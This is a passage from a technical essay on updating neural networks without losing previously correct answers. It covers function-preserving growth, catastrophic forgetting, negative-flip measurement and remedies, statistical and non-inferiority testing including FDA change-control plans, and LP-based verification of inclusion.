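where φ is the ordinary activation function. At a = 1 it passes x on unchanged, and training can then adjust a. This works for any continuous φ, including the sigmoid. In one test, they extended a well-known 16-layer image classifier into a more accurate one in a fifteenth of the time needed to train from scratch.

The method of Wei and colleagues can also widen a layer by setting some of the new weights to zero. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) explains why it is enough to zero either the incoming or the outgoing weights of the new units. Leaving aside the activation function, the new units add the product U₂ · U₁ to the old network's calculation, where U₁ holds their incoming weights and U₂ their outgoing ones. This product is zero if either matrix is zero. If both are zero, neither can start to change, because the gradient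 for each contains the other as a factor. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes this problem in widened language models, where training can keep adjusting the old small network inside the large one and never use the new units.

Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer combines an attention step, which moves information between words, with a small two-layer network. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) gives ways to enlarge a transformer along six dimensions while keeping its output exactly the same. These dimensions include the number of layers and the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. A new layer leaves the output unchanged if the output weights of both its parts and the final bias are set to zero.

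Widening the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer takes more care, because transformers normalise the list, dividing it by its root mean square. Doubling the list's length by adding zeros reduces the root mean square by a factor of √2, so the old entries are √2 times too large after normalisation. Gesmundo and Maile correct for this by rescaling the normalisation weights.

In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, Lok (2026) distinguishes two ways of adding a residual block to a transformer without changing the function the transformer computes. One sets the block's output weights to zero. The other multiplies the block's output by a single number, called a gate, that starts at zero. Lok used gates to extend a 12-layer language model with 253 million parameters to 48 layers and 857 million parameters. The two models had identical scores on a batch of test text.

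At this point the extended network is equivalent to the old one, including its errors. Only further training can improve it, but once that training begins, the network is no longer guaranteed to be as good as the old one. Chen and colleagues write that changes after the extension are sure to be improvements "so long as each local step is an improvement". Even then, a step that reduces the average loss can still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

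In C, if training leaves f's weights alone and only raises c, the outputs for x ≤ 0.5 never change and those above 0.5 only rise. Inclusion therefore holds for every positive c, and c = 10 removes over nine-tenths of f's error. But this depends on where the new unit becomes active. If the unit is ReLU(x − 0.4) instead and training again ends at c = 10, the extension still starts as an exact copy of f, but the final network switches to "positive" at about 0.418. Its error rate is 8.2%, down from f's 10%, but every one of its errors is a lost answer. Training f's own weights can also lose answers. If c stays at zero and f's bias rises from −0.6 to −0.45, the result is B.

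In real networks, the function starts to change as soon as the new parts begin to learn. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) reports that extended vision transformers matched the originals bit for bit in all six runs. After further training, the new layer's correction had grown from zero to 0.22 on a measure of its relative size.

An exact copy isn't always the best place to start training. Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubled the width of a small language model in several ways. Duplicating the units exactly gave the best results in short runs and in longer runs with added randomness. In longer runs without added randomness, a method that kept the old network in one half of each layer and left the other half inactive did better. Both methods preserved the old function exactly, so nobody could have used preservation to predict which would do better. *SPARKLING*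 (2026) found that copying without making the copies differ led to a higher final loss than a method that accepts a brief rise in loss after the extension.

Some developers extend a network without exactly preserving its outputs. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), on extending large language models, reports that breaking the rules for exact preservation did only minor harm, and less when adding width than when adding depth. In *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025), the loss jumped when the network gained layers, yet the final network still benefited from the earlier training. These studies judge success by the average loss at the end, so a temporary rise in loss has little effect on their results. They do not show whether the recovered network gets the same inputs right as the original did.

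### New data and forgetting

We can also apply the four premises to retraining on more data. The first is trivially true, because a network with the same structure can always return to its old weights. Training also usually improves the objective. But the objective is now computed on different data, and doing better on the new data may not mean doing better on the old inputs.

Suppose the owner retrains f only on inputs from [0.5, 1], where the right class is always "positive" and f is wrong 20% of the time. Raising the output lowers the loss on all of these inputs, so training can keep raising the bias. Once the bias reaches 0.1, the network is x + 0.1, which answers "positive" everywhere. It makes no errors on the new training data, but it no longer classifies any input in [0, 0.5) correctly, so its error on the full range is 50%. Training did not penalise these new errors because the new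 data has no inputs below 0.5.

This effect is called catastrophic forgetting, and *CapTrack* (2026) traces research on it to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many inputs, so a change that helps with one kind of input can alter the answers to others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier findings of forgetting in large language models, including a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after several rounds of fine-tuning. It also lists evidence that fine-tuning can make a model misidentify the task without losing the underlying ability. This distinction matters for recovering the ability, but the answer counts as lost either way.

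The obvious remedy is to include old examples in the new training set. Old inputs then count towards the objective again, though gains on new examples can still outweigh losses on old ones. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that people who fine-tune a language model rarely have its original training data, because much of it is proprietary. The method proposed there needs no old data. It rests on a proof that the forgetting caused by one training step is at most proportional to

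learning rate × √(loss on the current batch),

where the learning rate sets the size of the step. Unfamiliar examples produce a high loss, so the method takes smaller steps on them. This limits the overall amount of forgetting without protecting any particular answer.

Another remedy is to extend the network and train only the new weights. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) tried this on a Google language model with one billion parameters. They duplicated units and halved their outgoing weights, as in Net2Net, and then taught the model new tasks. They checked its old abilities with WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation, or on judging whether one sentence follows from another, reduced the WinoGrande score to nearly zero. Training only the new weights kept the score within about 2% of its original value, with similar or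 better results on the new tasks. A variant for mathematical problems, which also trained some of the old weights, gradually lost accuracy on WinoGrande as more layers were extended. Even the stable score is an average, so the model may have lost some right answers and gained others.

Lok's experiment also left the old weights untouched, but its outcome was much worse. After the new layers trained on a collection of books, the model's perplexity on its original text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, rose from 25.9 to between 92 and 93. When the new layers then trained on computer code, perplexity on the books rose from 28 to 481. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so we can't tell from them how often the method works. But Lok's result shows that a network's function can change even when its old weights don't, because the new parts also act on old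 inputs, as the unit ReLU(x − 0.4) does.

Lok also measured how many independent ways of changing the output the new layers provided. The count was 36 both before and after the additional training, so a shortage of capacity did not cause the forgetting. Setting the gates back to zero would restore the old network exactly, but it would also remove everything the new layers had learned. To keep the new layers active and be certain that the network still gives the old answers, the owner needs a proof about the trained network.

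## Counting lost answers: how often updates break what worked, and how to test for it

Most owners have no such proof and rely on tests. A test can reveal lost answers if the owner runs both networks on the same labelled examples and compares their answers one example at a time. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure that later studies have adopted.

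### Flips and accuracy

Every test input falls into one of four groups:

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | kept | negative flip |
| Old network wrong | positive flip | still wrong |

The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test inputs, and the positive flip rate is the same fraction for positive flips. In these terms, the earlier equation for error rates becomes

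accuracy gain = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

In the one-dimensional example, B has a positive flip rate of 10% and a negative flip rate of 5%, while A has 5% and 0%. Both gain 5 points of accuracy, so the owner can't tell from accuracy alone that B breaks some answers that were correct and A doesn't.

Published rates are not always comparable, because some authors divide the lost answers by the old network's right answers instead of by all inputs. For B, that gives 5/90, or 5.6%. The negative flip rate also can't exceed the new network's error rate, so a very accurate network will have a low rate however different it is from its predecessor. Yan and colleagues correct for this with a relative rate:

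relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate)

The denominator is the expected rate if the two networks' errors were independent. For B it is 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, so the relative rate is about 111%. B therefore loses slightly more answers than a network with the same accuracy and independent errors would.

### How often updates lose answers

Yan and colleagues compared publicly available classifiers on ImageNet's validation images. Replacing AlexNet, an early design, with a 152-layer residual network greatly reduced the error rate, but 3% of all images went from being classified correctly to being classified incorrectly. In many of the pairs they compared, the share of images that changed this way, called the negative flip rate, was of the same order as the accuracy gain.

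Answers also changed between networks of the same design. Two of the 152-layer networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Equal accuracy means equally many flips in each direction, so Yan and colleagues put the negative flip rate at 5.2%, though it would be lower if both networks got some of those images wrong in different ways. They also trained a smaller network twice and counted the flips directly. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, yet 6.44% of the images, about 3,200 out of 50,000, went from right to wrong. The relative rate was 30%, so the two runs shared many of their errors but far from all of them.

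More recent measurements show the same pattern outside image recognition. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small classifiers on nine data sets of molecules and materials. They trained each network on its own random resample of the training examples, which imitates retraining on fresh data. Across the data sets, two such networks differed on average by only 1.3 to 4.2 points in accuracy, but they labeled 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples differently.

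Those percentages count changes in both directions. With only two classes, every changed label turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so we can use the equation above to separate gains from losses. On BACE, a data set about whether molecules block a certain enzyme, 16.1% of labels changed and accuracy differed by 1.8 points. About 7% of the molecules therefore went from right to wrong if the better network replaced the worse one, or about 9% if the worse replaced the better.

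The training sets in that study were small, with 304 to 4,658 examples, but more data may not fully solve the problem. In simulations of health predictions, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found that 5,000 training examples made individual predictions steadier but not stable. For neural networks, changing only the random seed moved the predictions about as much as resampling the data did. Nearly all the instability affected people whose predicted risk was close to the decision threshold. Many flips are therefore probably near ties, where the old network may have been right partly by luck. However, Ricci and colleagues note that even confident answers can flip, for example when a misleading pattern in the data influences the network.

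Search systems lose answers too. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced BM25, a keyword-matching formula, with neural networks trained for search. A search succeeded if at least one relevant passage appeared in the first ten results. On 3,452 general-knowledge questions, the best network raised successes from 1,600 to 2,959. It fixed 1,422 searches and broke 63, which is 3.9% of the old successes or 1.8% of all questions. Small changes to BM25's own settings broke about a third as many, 20 to 23. On 648 finance questions, another network fixed 184 searches and broke 28, or 9.2% of the old successes.

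The result depended heavily on the specification. A third set contained questions that need evidence from several passages. On this set, the new networks lost 1.9% to 2.4% of the old successes when the search had to return only one relevant passage, and 12.3% to 17.3% when it had to return all of them. An owner who counts flips under a lenient specification can miss most of them. The same caution applies to language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* also counts flips in these models.

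An answer can also stay correct after an update but become easier to overturn. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) call it a robustness negative flip when an attacker can't make the old network misclassify an image by changing it slightly, but can do so with the new one. They separately attacked seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all trained to resist such attacks, on 2,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Even when the new network resisted attack more often overall, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips. In one update, the attack's success rate fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.3% of the images were negative flips. By the equation above, 7.2% must have changed from vulnerable to resistant.

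These counts are estimates, because an attack can fail to find a damaging change that exists. The old network may already have been vulnerable on some images counted as lost, and the new one may be vulnerable on images where the attack failed.

Adding classes makes lost answers more likely, as in the CIFAR100 results described earlier. Ricci and colleagues also trained an ImageNet classifier on some of the classes and then another on all 1,000. The error rate on the original classes rose from 25.55% to 28.40%, and 9.15% of the images in those classes were classified correctly by the first classifier but incorrectly by the second.

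### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give extra weight to training examples that the old network got right, as Bansal and colleagues did with their penalty for making updates compatible. Yan and colleagues tried the same weighting when they trained the smaller ImageNet network twice, but it reduced the negative flip rate only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, it raised the rate from 7.77% to 11.07%. Yan and colleagues explain that a weight large enough to have an effect tends to make the network memorise those examples.

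Distillation worked better. The training objective in their method, focal distillation, adds a second term to the ordinary loss L:

L + λ · sum over training examples of (α + β · r(x)) · ½‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

Here f(x) and g(x) are the two networks' lists of scores, and r(x) is 1 if the old network is right on x and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 0, this is ordinary distillation, which copies the old network's errors along with its right answers. Raising β makes the new network imitate the old one more closely where the old one was right. The new network learns from the old network's score for every class, which contains more information than the label alone. The negative flip rate fell to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. The owner needs the old network only during training.

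Focal distillation can damage properties it doesn't train for. Angioni and colleagues applied it to ten updates of attack-resistant classifiers. It reduced ordinary negative flips by 1.58 percentage points on average but increased robustness negative flips by 11.05 points. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 84% of the images, up from 41%. The training used only unaltered images, so it didn't reward resistance to attack.

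Angioni and colleagues' method trains a network on images altered to fool it. The network learns to imitate the old network on altered images that the old network still gets right, and to imitate the more robust replacement on all the altered images. This reduced ordinary flips by 1 point and robustness flips by only 0.18 points on average. The researchers also prove that limiting the rate of lost answers on the training examples limits it on new inputs from the same distribution, up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. This doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will be kept.

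When the owner adds classes, Ricci and colleagues preserve the old classes' margins by adding a constant k to the new classes' scores during training. Suppose an old class scores 2 on one of its images, a new class scores 1, and k = 1. The two tie during training, so the network has to learn to score the old class higher. After training, the owner removes k and the old class keeps its larger margin. But the new classes get smaller margins. To compensate, they distil from two networks, the old one and another trained normally on all the classes, which requires one additional training run. On ImageNet, the negative flip rate fell from 9.15% to about 6%.

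Weight interpolation needs no change to the training objective. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, continue training the old network on old and new data together and then average the weights before and after:

final weights = α · old weights + (1 − α) · retrained weights

In the one-dimensional example, the bias is −0.6 in f and −0.45 in B. Averaging them with α = 0.5 gives a bias of −0.525, and the resulting network is wrong only on [0.5, 0.525). It loses none of f's right answers, and its error rate of 2.5% is lower than either network's. With α = 0.1, the bias is −0.465, and the network still loses f's right answers on [0.465, 0.5).

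The average works so well here because the ideal bias, −0.5, lies between the two. In a network with several layers, the output doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so the owner has to test different values of α. Schumann and colleagues did this for text classifiers that were given more data or more classes. In all but one experiment, they found an average that matched the retrained network's accuracy with significantly fewer negative flips, in some cases only a third as many. The averaged network takes no more computation to run than the original, but the method requires both networks to have the same structure.

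An ensemble averages the scores of several networks, so random variation in any single training run matters less. Yan and colleagues used ensembles for both the old and the new version, and the negative flip rate fell to 1.70%. Each ensemble had 187 million parameters, compared with 12 million for a single network. This approach also requires the owner to have built the old version as an ensemble.

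Prastalo and Jablonka found that ensembles did not reliably help. The difference from Yan and colleagues' result probably comes from the training data. Yan and colleagues trained both versions on the same images, so averaging over random starting weights addressed the main source of variation. Prastalo and Jablonka changed the training data between versions, but trained all members of each ensemble on the same resample. When they gave each of five members its own resample, the number of changed labels fell by 40% to 54%, though this took five times as much training. They also used a single extra retraining to find unstable examples. When they ranked test examples by how far their predictions moved, the top 30% contained 58% to 100% of the flips, so an owner can check those first.

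Gated fusion keeps the old network in service. Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, combine the two networks' scores:

final scores = (1 − a) · old scores / T + a · new scores

T is a constant that adjusts the scale of the old scores. A small additional network, the gate, sets a to a value between 0 and 1 for each input. Training uses only the ordinary loss, which is lower when the gate relies on the old network for inputs that the new one would get wrong. Lai and colleagues first train the new network alone so that the gate doesn't favour the old one just because it starts out better trained.

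Gated fusion was tested on upgrades of BERT, a language network, here used to classify sentences. On film reviews, moving to a larger version raised accuracy from 92.0% to 93.1% but had a negative flip rate of 2.18%. Gated fusion reduced that rate to 0.78% at almost the same accuracy. A fixed half-and-half mixture of the old and new networks' outputs reached 1.06%, so most of the reduction came from keeping the old network and the rest from the gate. The owner has to run both networks on every input, or store the old one's outputs for inputs that come up repeatedly.

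| Method | Test | Negative flip rate | Extra cost when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on old right answers (Yan and colleagues) | ImageNet, same design trained twice | 6.44% → 5.72% | none |
| Focal distillation (Yan and colleagues) | same | 6.44% → 2.35% | none |
| Ensembles for both versions (Yan and colleagues) | same | 6.44% → 1.70% | about 16 times the parameters |
| Margin-preserving training (Ricci and colleagues) | ImageNet, classes added | 9.15% → 6.02% | none |
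| Gated fusion (Lai and colleagues) | film reviews, larger network | 2.18% → 0.78% | old network keeps running |

None of these methods brings the rate to zero. A search system can reach zero by returning the results of both versions. Irankhah and Arif note that the combined list contains every passage the old system found, so no success can be lost, but the list may be twice as long. When they limited the combined list to ten passages, one of the networks broke 23 searches instead of 97, and its net gain fell from 1,177 to 873. A classifier can't combine results this way because it has to give a single answer.

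### Testing whether gains outnumber losses

Suppose an owner runs both networks on 10,000 inputs and finds 200 positive and 150 negative flips. Accuracy has risen by 0.5 points, which might be chance. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the flips, because inputs that both networks get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide which network is more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. With P positive and N negative flips, the test statistic is

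(P − N)² / (P + N) = (200 − 150)² / 350 ≈ 7.1.

For equally accurate networks, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and 7.1 less than 1% of the time. The gain is therefore statistically significant. (When there are only a few flips, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.) A formula that Irankhah and Arif use for the net gain also gives a 95% confidence interval:

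P − N ± 1.96 · √(P + N − (P − N)²/n)

Here n is the number of inputs. The result is 50 ± 37, so the true gain is probably between 0.13 and 0.87 points.

Running both networks on the same inputs makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the old network is 90% accurate. If the owner had tested each network on its own sample of 10,000 inputs, the 0.5-point gain would not have been significant, because the threshold would have been about 0.8 points.

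But the significance of a gain is a poor measure of the losses. The network in this example lost 150 answers. A network with 900 positive and 780 negative flips would score about 8.6, which is stronger evidence of improvement, even though it would have lost five times as many answers.

An update can also cause many losses with no clear net gain. In the update by Angioni and colleagues described above, 144 of the 2,000 images gained resistance to attack and 126 lost it. The statistic is 18²/270 = 1.2, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

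### Putting a limit on the losses

An owner who cares about lost answers should therefore report the negative flip rate with its own confidence interval. For 150 flips in 10,000 inputs, the rate is 1.5% and the 95% interval is about 1.3% to 1.8%. It also helps to calculate the rate separately for important groups, such as elderly patients.

Even when a test finds no negative flips, the true rate may not be zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. With no flips in 10,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.03%, and a service that handles a million inputs a day could still be losing up to 300 answers daily.

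Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million inputs, but people don't have to label all of them. A negative flip always changes the answer, so the owner can run both networks on unlabelled inputs and ask for labels only where the networks disagree.

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as those the network will receive in use. Ten thousand frames from one video contain far less information than ten thousand separate photographs. The calculation also assumes that the owner did not use the test inputs to develop the network. An owner who tries twenty values of α and keeps the one with no flips on the test set has chosen that value partly because it suits the test set, and needs fresh inputs to apply the 3/n rule.

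### Non-inferiority and planned updates to medical devices

Sometimes the owner accepts a slight fall in a figure, for instance in exchange for an improvement elsewhere. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for checking that the fall is small, because the difference can be non-significant simply because the sample was too small. A careless owner could therefore pass the test by testing less.

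A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the new network is not unacceptably worse than the old one. The owner first fixes the largest acceptable fall in performance, called the non-inferiority margin, which is unrelated to the margin between two classes' scores. The new network passes only if the confidence interval for the change excludes falls of that size or larger. With a small sample, the interval is wide and the network fails.

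Suppose a hospital monitor raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. On 1,000 recorded episodes, the old version detects 900. The new version misses 30 of those and detects 20 that the old one missed, so its detection rate is 1 point lower. The formula above puts the change between −2.4 and +0.4 points. The new version passes if the non-inferiority margin is 3 points and fails if it is 2. If it had lost 90 detections and gained 80, its detection rate would still be 1 point lower, but the interval would extend down to −3.6 points and the new version would fail even with the 3-point margin. Frequent flips therefore make the test harder to pass, although a large enough sample can compensate.

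The owner must choose the margin before seeing the results, and statistics alone can't determine it. In drug trials, the margin must usually be smaller than the old treatment's known advantage over no treatment. If nurses without a monitor would notice 80% of the episodes, a margin of 10 points would allow a new monitor that adds nothing to their care. The acceptable drop is usually much smaller than this upper limit and depends on how much harm a missed episode does and what patients gain from the new monitor.

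The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar monitor as an example in its guidance on AI medical devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Under this guidance, a manufacturer can get future updates authorised in advance by submitting a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application for each one.

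The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance includes an example in which a manufacturer wants to retrain a monitor to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer has to show that false alarms fall significantly while the detection rate stays within a stated non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The guidance doesn't specify the size of the margin, but manufacturers should state which clinical considerations they used to set their criteria. If an update fails those criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, its plan should require it to record the failure and withhold the update.

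Non-inferiority tests and limits on negative flips both permit small losses, which can add up over successive updates. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent one. Manufacturers should also plan how to evaluate high-risk groups and how to keep test data away from the people developing the device.

The criteria in the agency's examples concern overall rates, such as those of detections and false alarms, so an update can meet them while missing patients whom the old version detected. One question for manufacturers, which comes closer to counting flips, is whether they will rerun patients' earlier data through the updated model and tell patients about clinically meaningful differences.

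Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general.

### What a random sample can miss

A random sample of inputs may miss rare cases entirely. If a disease affects one patient in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 patients has about a 90% chance of including nobody with the disease. The owner can collect such cases separately and apply the same statistics to them. With 300 independent cases and no negative flips, the upper limit on the negative flip rate among patients with that disease is about 1%.

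The limit also stops applying when the mix of inputs changes, as it did for B on [0.4, 0.52]. For medical devices, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will monitor performance after an update and whether they have criteria for returning to the previous version. An owner who keeps the old network running can watch for a change without waiting for labels, because the share of inputs on which the two networks disagree is at least as large as the negative flip rate.

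Random sampling gives the least protection when someone chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose a new network loses answers only between 0.3 and 0.3001, which is 0.01% of the input range. A random test of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of missing that interval, but anyone who discovers it can trigger the fault every time. The owner can search for such inputs with an attack, as Angioni and colleagues did, and every lost answer the attack finds is a counterexample to inclusion. If the attack finds nothing, a counterexample may still exist in the region.

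## Proving inclusion on a region by comparing margins

To rule out a counterexample that no attack has found, the owner needs a proof that covers every input in the region. The region is usually the neighbourhood of one labelled picture, as in local robustness, so the same class c is right throughout. A counterexample to inclusion is then an input x in the region for which

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every rival class j, and g_c(x) ≤ g_k(x) for some rival class k.

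At such an input the old network ranks the right class first and the new one does not.

### How hard the search is

This search is at least as hard as verifying a single network. If the old network ignores its input and always gives the right class a score of 1 and every other class 0, it is right everywhere, so a counterexample to inclusion is any input that the new network gets wrong. Any method that always decides inclusion would therefore also decide whether a single network is robust around a picture, which is NP-hard.

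Teuber and colleagues use the same device in their proof about Top-1 equivalence. Their first network always scores one class exactly 2 above the other, so the two networks disagree only where the second picks the other class. If the first network's constant answer is also correct, every disagreement is a counterexample to inclusion, so the proof covers inclusion as well as equivalence.

The hardness comes from logic. If a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), a network can compute "at least one of them is true" as

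1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

Adding up many such conditions gives the number that hold. Finding an input that satisfies all of them amounts to solving 3SAT, which is NP-complete.

Checking a proposed solution is much easier, because both networks are linear once we know which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero. A computer can then quickly determine whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. Deciding whether there is any counterexample to inclusion is therefore NP-complete, as it is for Top-1 equivalence, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. These results describe the worst case, and the proofs use pairs of networks with little in common. A retrained network often resembles its predecessor, which can make the comparison easier.

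### From probabilities to margins

In a 2025 paper at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Baninajjar and colleagues avoid the exact search by proving a stronger property. For each network, they divide the softmax probability of the right class by that of a rival, then divide the new network's ratio by the old one's. If the result is at least 1, the right class is at least as probable relative to that rival under the new network as under the old one.

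Suppose a picture shows a 7 and the rival is 1. The old network scores them 4 and 2, so it makes "7" e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "1". The new network scores them 6 and 3, which gives e³, or about 20.1. The quotient is e, and its logarithm is 1, which is also the difference between the two margins, 3 − 2. The same holds for any scores:

logarithm of the quotient = (g_c(x) − g_j(x)) − (f_c(x) − f_j(x)).

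The method minimises this difference over the region, with both networks receiving the same x. It does this once for each rival class, so a classifier with ten classes needs nine minimisations. If no minimum is negative, the new network's margins are at least as large as the old one's on every input in the region, which is margin preservation. Inclusion follows because wherever the old network is right, all its margins are positive, so the new network's are too. The proof must cover every rival, since any class left out could still score higher than the right one.

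### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

The ReLUs make the exact minimisation intractable, so Baninajjar and colleagues replace them with linear conditions. Suppose a unit's input z can range from l to u over the region, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l).

These conditions describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. With l = −1 and u = 3, for example, the true output at z = 0 is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.75. A unit whose input cannot change sign is linear and needs no approximation.

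*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) derives the same triangle from an exact encoding. The encoding gives each undecided ReLU a variable that is 0 when the unit outputs zero and 1 when it passes its input on. Letting this variable take any value between 0 and 1 produces the triangle.

The problem is now a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and all the conditions are linear, and standard software can solve it efficiently. The triangles only add possibilities, so the relaxed minimum is never above the true one. If it is not negative for any rival, the proof is sound. A negative minimum may mean that the new network loses a correct answer, that a margin shrinks without changing the answer, or that the triangles are too loose. To check, the owner can run both networks on the input where the linear program reached its minimum. If the old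 network is right and the new one is wrong, that input is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the owner can split the region and try again.

The triangle relaxation can be too loose to prove margin preservation even when the two networks are identical. Suppose the old network's margin is 1 + ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the new network is an exact copy. The true difference between their margins is always 0. But at x = 0 the triangle allows any ReLU output from 0 to 0.5, and the linear program doesn't require the two copies to have the same output. An output of 0 for the new network and 0.5 for the old one is therefore allowed, which gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the difference.

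A similar problem can arise inside one network. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs pairs of ReLUs whose inputs always sum to a positive constant, so at least one must be active. A relaxation that treats them independently may still allow both to output zero.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* includes TwinStream, a set of 81 test problems that each subtract a network's output from that of an identical copy and add a positive constant. The result is positive by construction, but verifiers still have to prove it. The networks had at most 25 units per layer. Methods that split the input range did worst. The exact encoding with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU did best, but it becomes slow on larger networks. An alternative is to track the difference between corresponding units layer by layer.

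### Why both networks need the same input

The one-dimensional example shows what the shared input contributes. The right class changes at 0.5, so we treat the two halves of [0, 1] separately. On [0.5, 1] the right class is "positive" and the margins are

- x − 0.6 for f, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.4
- x − 0.55 for A, which ranges from −0.05 to 0.45

When both networks receive the same input, A's margin exceeds f's by 0.05 everywhere, so the joint bound is +0.05 and A passes. If we bound each network separately, we have to allow for A's smallest margin occurring together with f's largest. The bound is then −0.05 − 0.4 = −0.45, which is too low to show that A passes.

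The separate bound can never be the better one, because replacing both margins by these extremes can only lower the result.

On [0, 0.5) the right class is "negative", so the margins change sign. A's margin is 0.55 − x and f's is 0.6 − x. A's margin is now 0.05 smaller everywhere, so the test fails, although both networks classify every point in this half correctly and inclusion holds.

| New network | Joint bound on [0.5, 1] | Separate bound | Joint bound on [0, 0.5) | Separate bound | Inclusion |
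|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.05 | −0.55 | holds |
| B | +0.15 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.65 | fails |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | holds |

Network C passes the check on both halves. Its extra unit adds 10·(x − 0.5) to the margin when x is above 0.5 and nothing when x is below. The unit's input keeps the same sign throughout each half, so the linear program doesn't need the triangle relaxation and its bound is exact.

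A and B both fail on the lower half because each is f with a higher bias. With two classes, raising the bias lowers the margin of one class by exactly as much as it raises the margin of the other. The margin test therefore rejects every such change, even one that causes no new errors.

### Getting more from a negative bound

A negative bound is still useful. Baninajjar and colleagues note that their method can use thresholds other than zero. If the new network's margin against every rival falls by at most t, it keeps every right answer that the old network gave with margins above t. For A on [0, 0.5), t is 0.05 and f's margin is always above 0.1, so A keeps all of f's right answers. For B, t is 0.15, so the guarantee covers inputs where 0.6 − x > 0.15, or x < 0.45. B does lose the right answers from 0.45 up.

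The owner can also multiply the new network's scores by a positive number before comparing them, which changes no answer. If we double A's scores, the difference on the lower half becomes

2 · (0.55 − x) − (0.6 − x) = 0.5 − x,

which is positive for every x below 0.5. On the upper half it is x − 0.5, which is never negative. A now passes on both halves, so its earlier failure was a matter of scale. B cannot pass on the lower half at any scale, because its margin there is negative near 0.5 while f's is positive.

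In a footnote, Baninajjar and colleagues describe how to test plain inclusion directly. The linear program minimises the new network's margin alone, and "the old network's margin is positive" becomes one of the conditions:

minimise g_c(x) − g_j(x), subject to f_c(x) − f_k(x) > 0 for every rival k.

If the minimum is positive for every rival j, inclusion holds. If no input satisfies the conditions, the old network is never right in the region and inclusion holds trivially. In the example, this version gives the correct result for all three candidates. Where f is right, A's margin is at least 0.05 on both halves and C's is at least 0.1, while B's drops to −0.05 for inputs just below 0.5.

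Except for ties, the footnote's version proves inclusion whenever the margin version does, using the same triangles. The margin version succeeds only if, at each input, the lowest margin the triangles allow for the new network is at least the highest margin they allow for the old one. The new network's margin must then be positive wherever the old network's can be positive. The footnote's version also works for the identical copies above, because the copy's margin is never below 1. However, Baninajjar and colleagues designed their method for margin preservation, and their experiments use the margin version.

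Teuber and colleagues use a linear program of the same form for Top-1 equivalence, with the old network's answer as a condition. They have to consider every class the old network might choose, which takes up to 90 minimisations for ten classes. Proving inclusion takes nine, because only the correct class has to be considered.

### Successive updates

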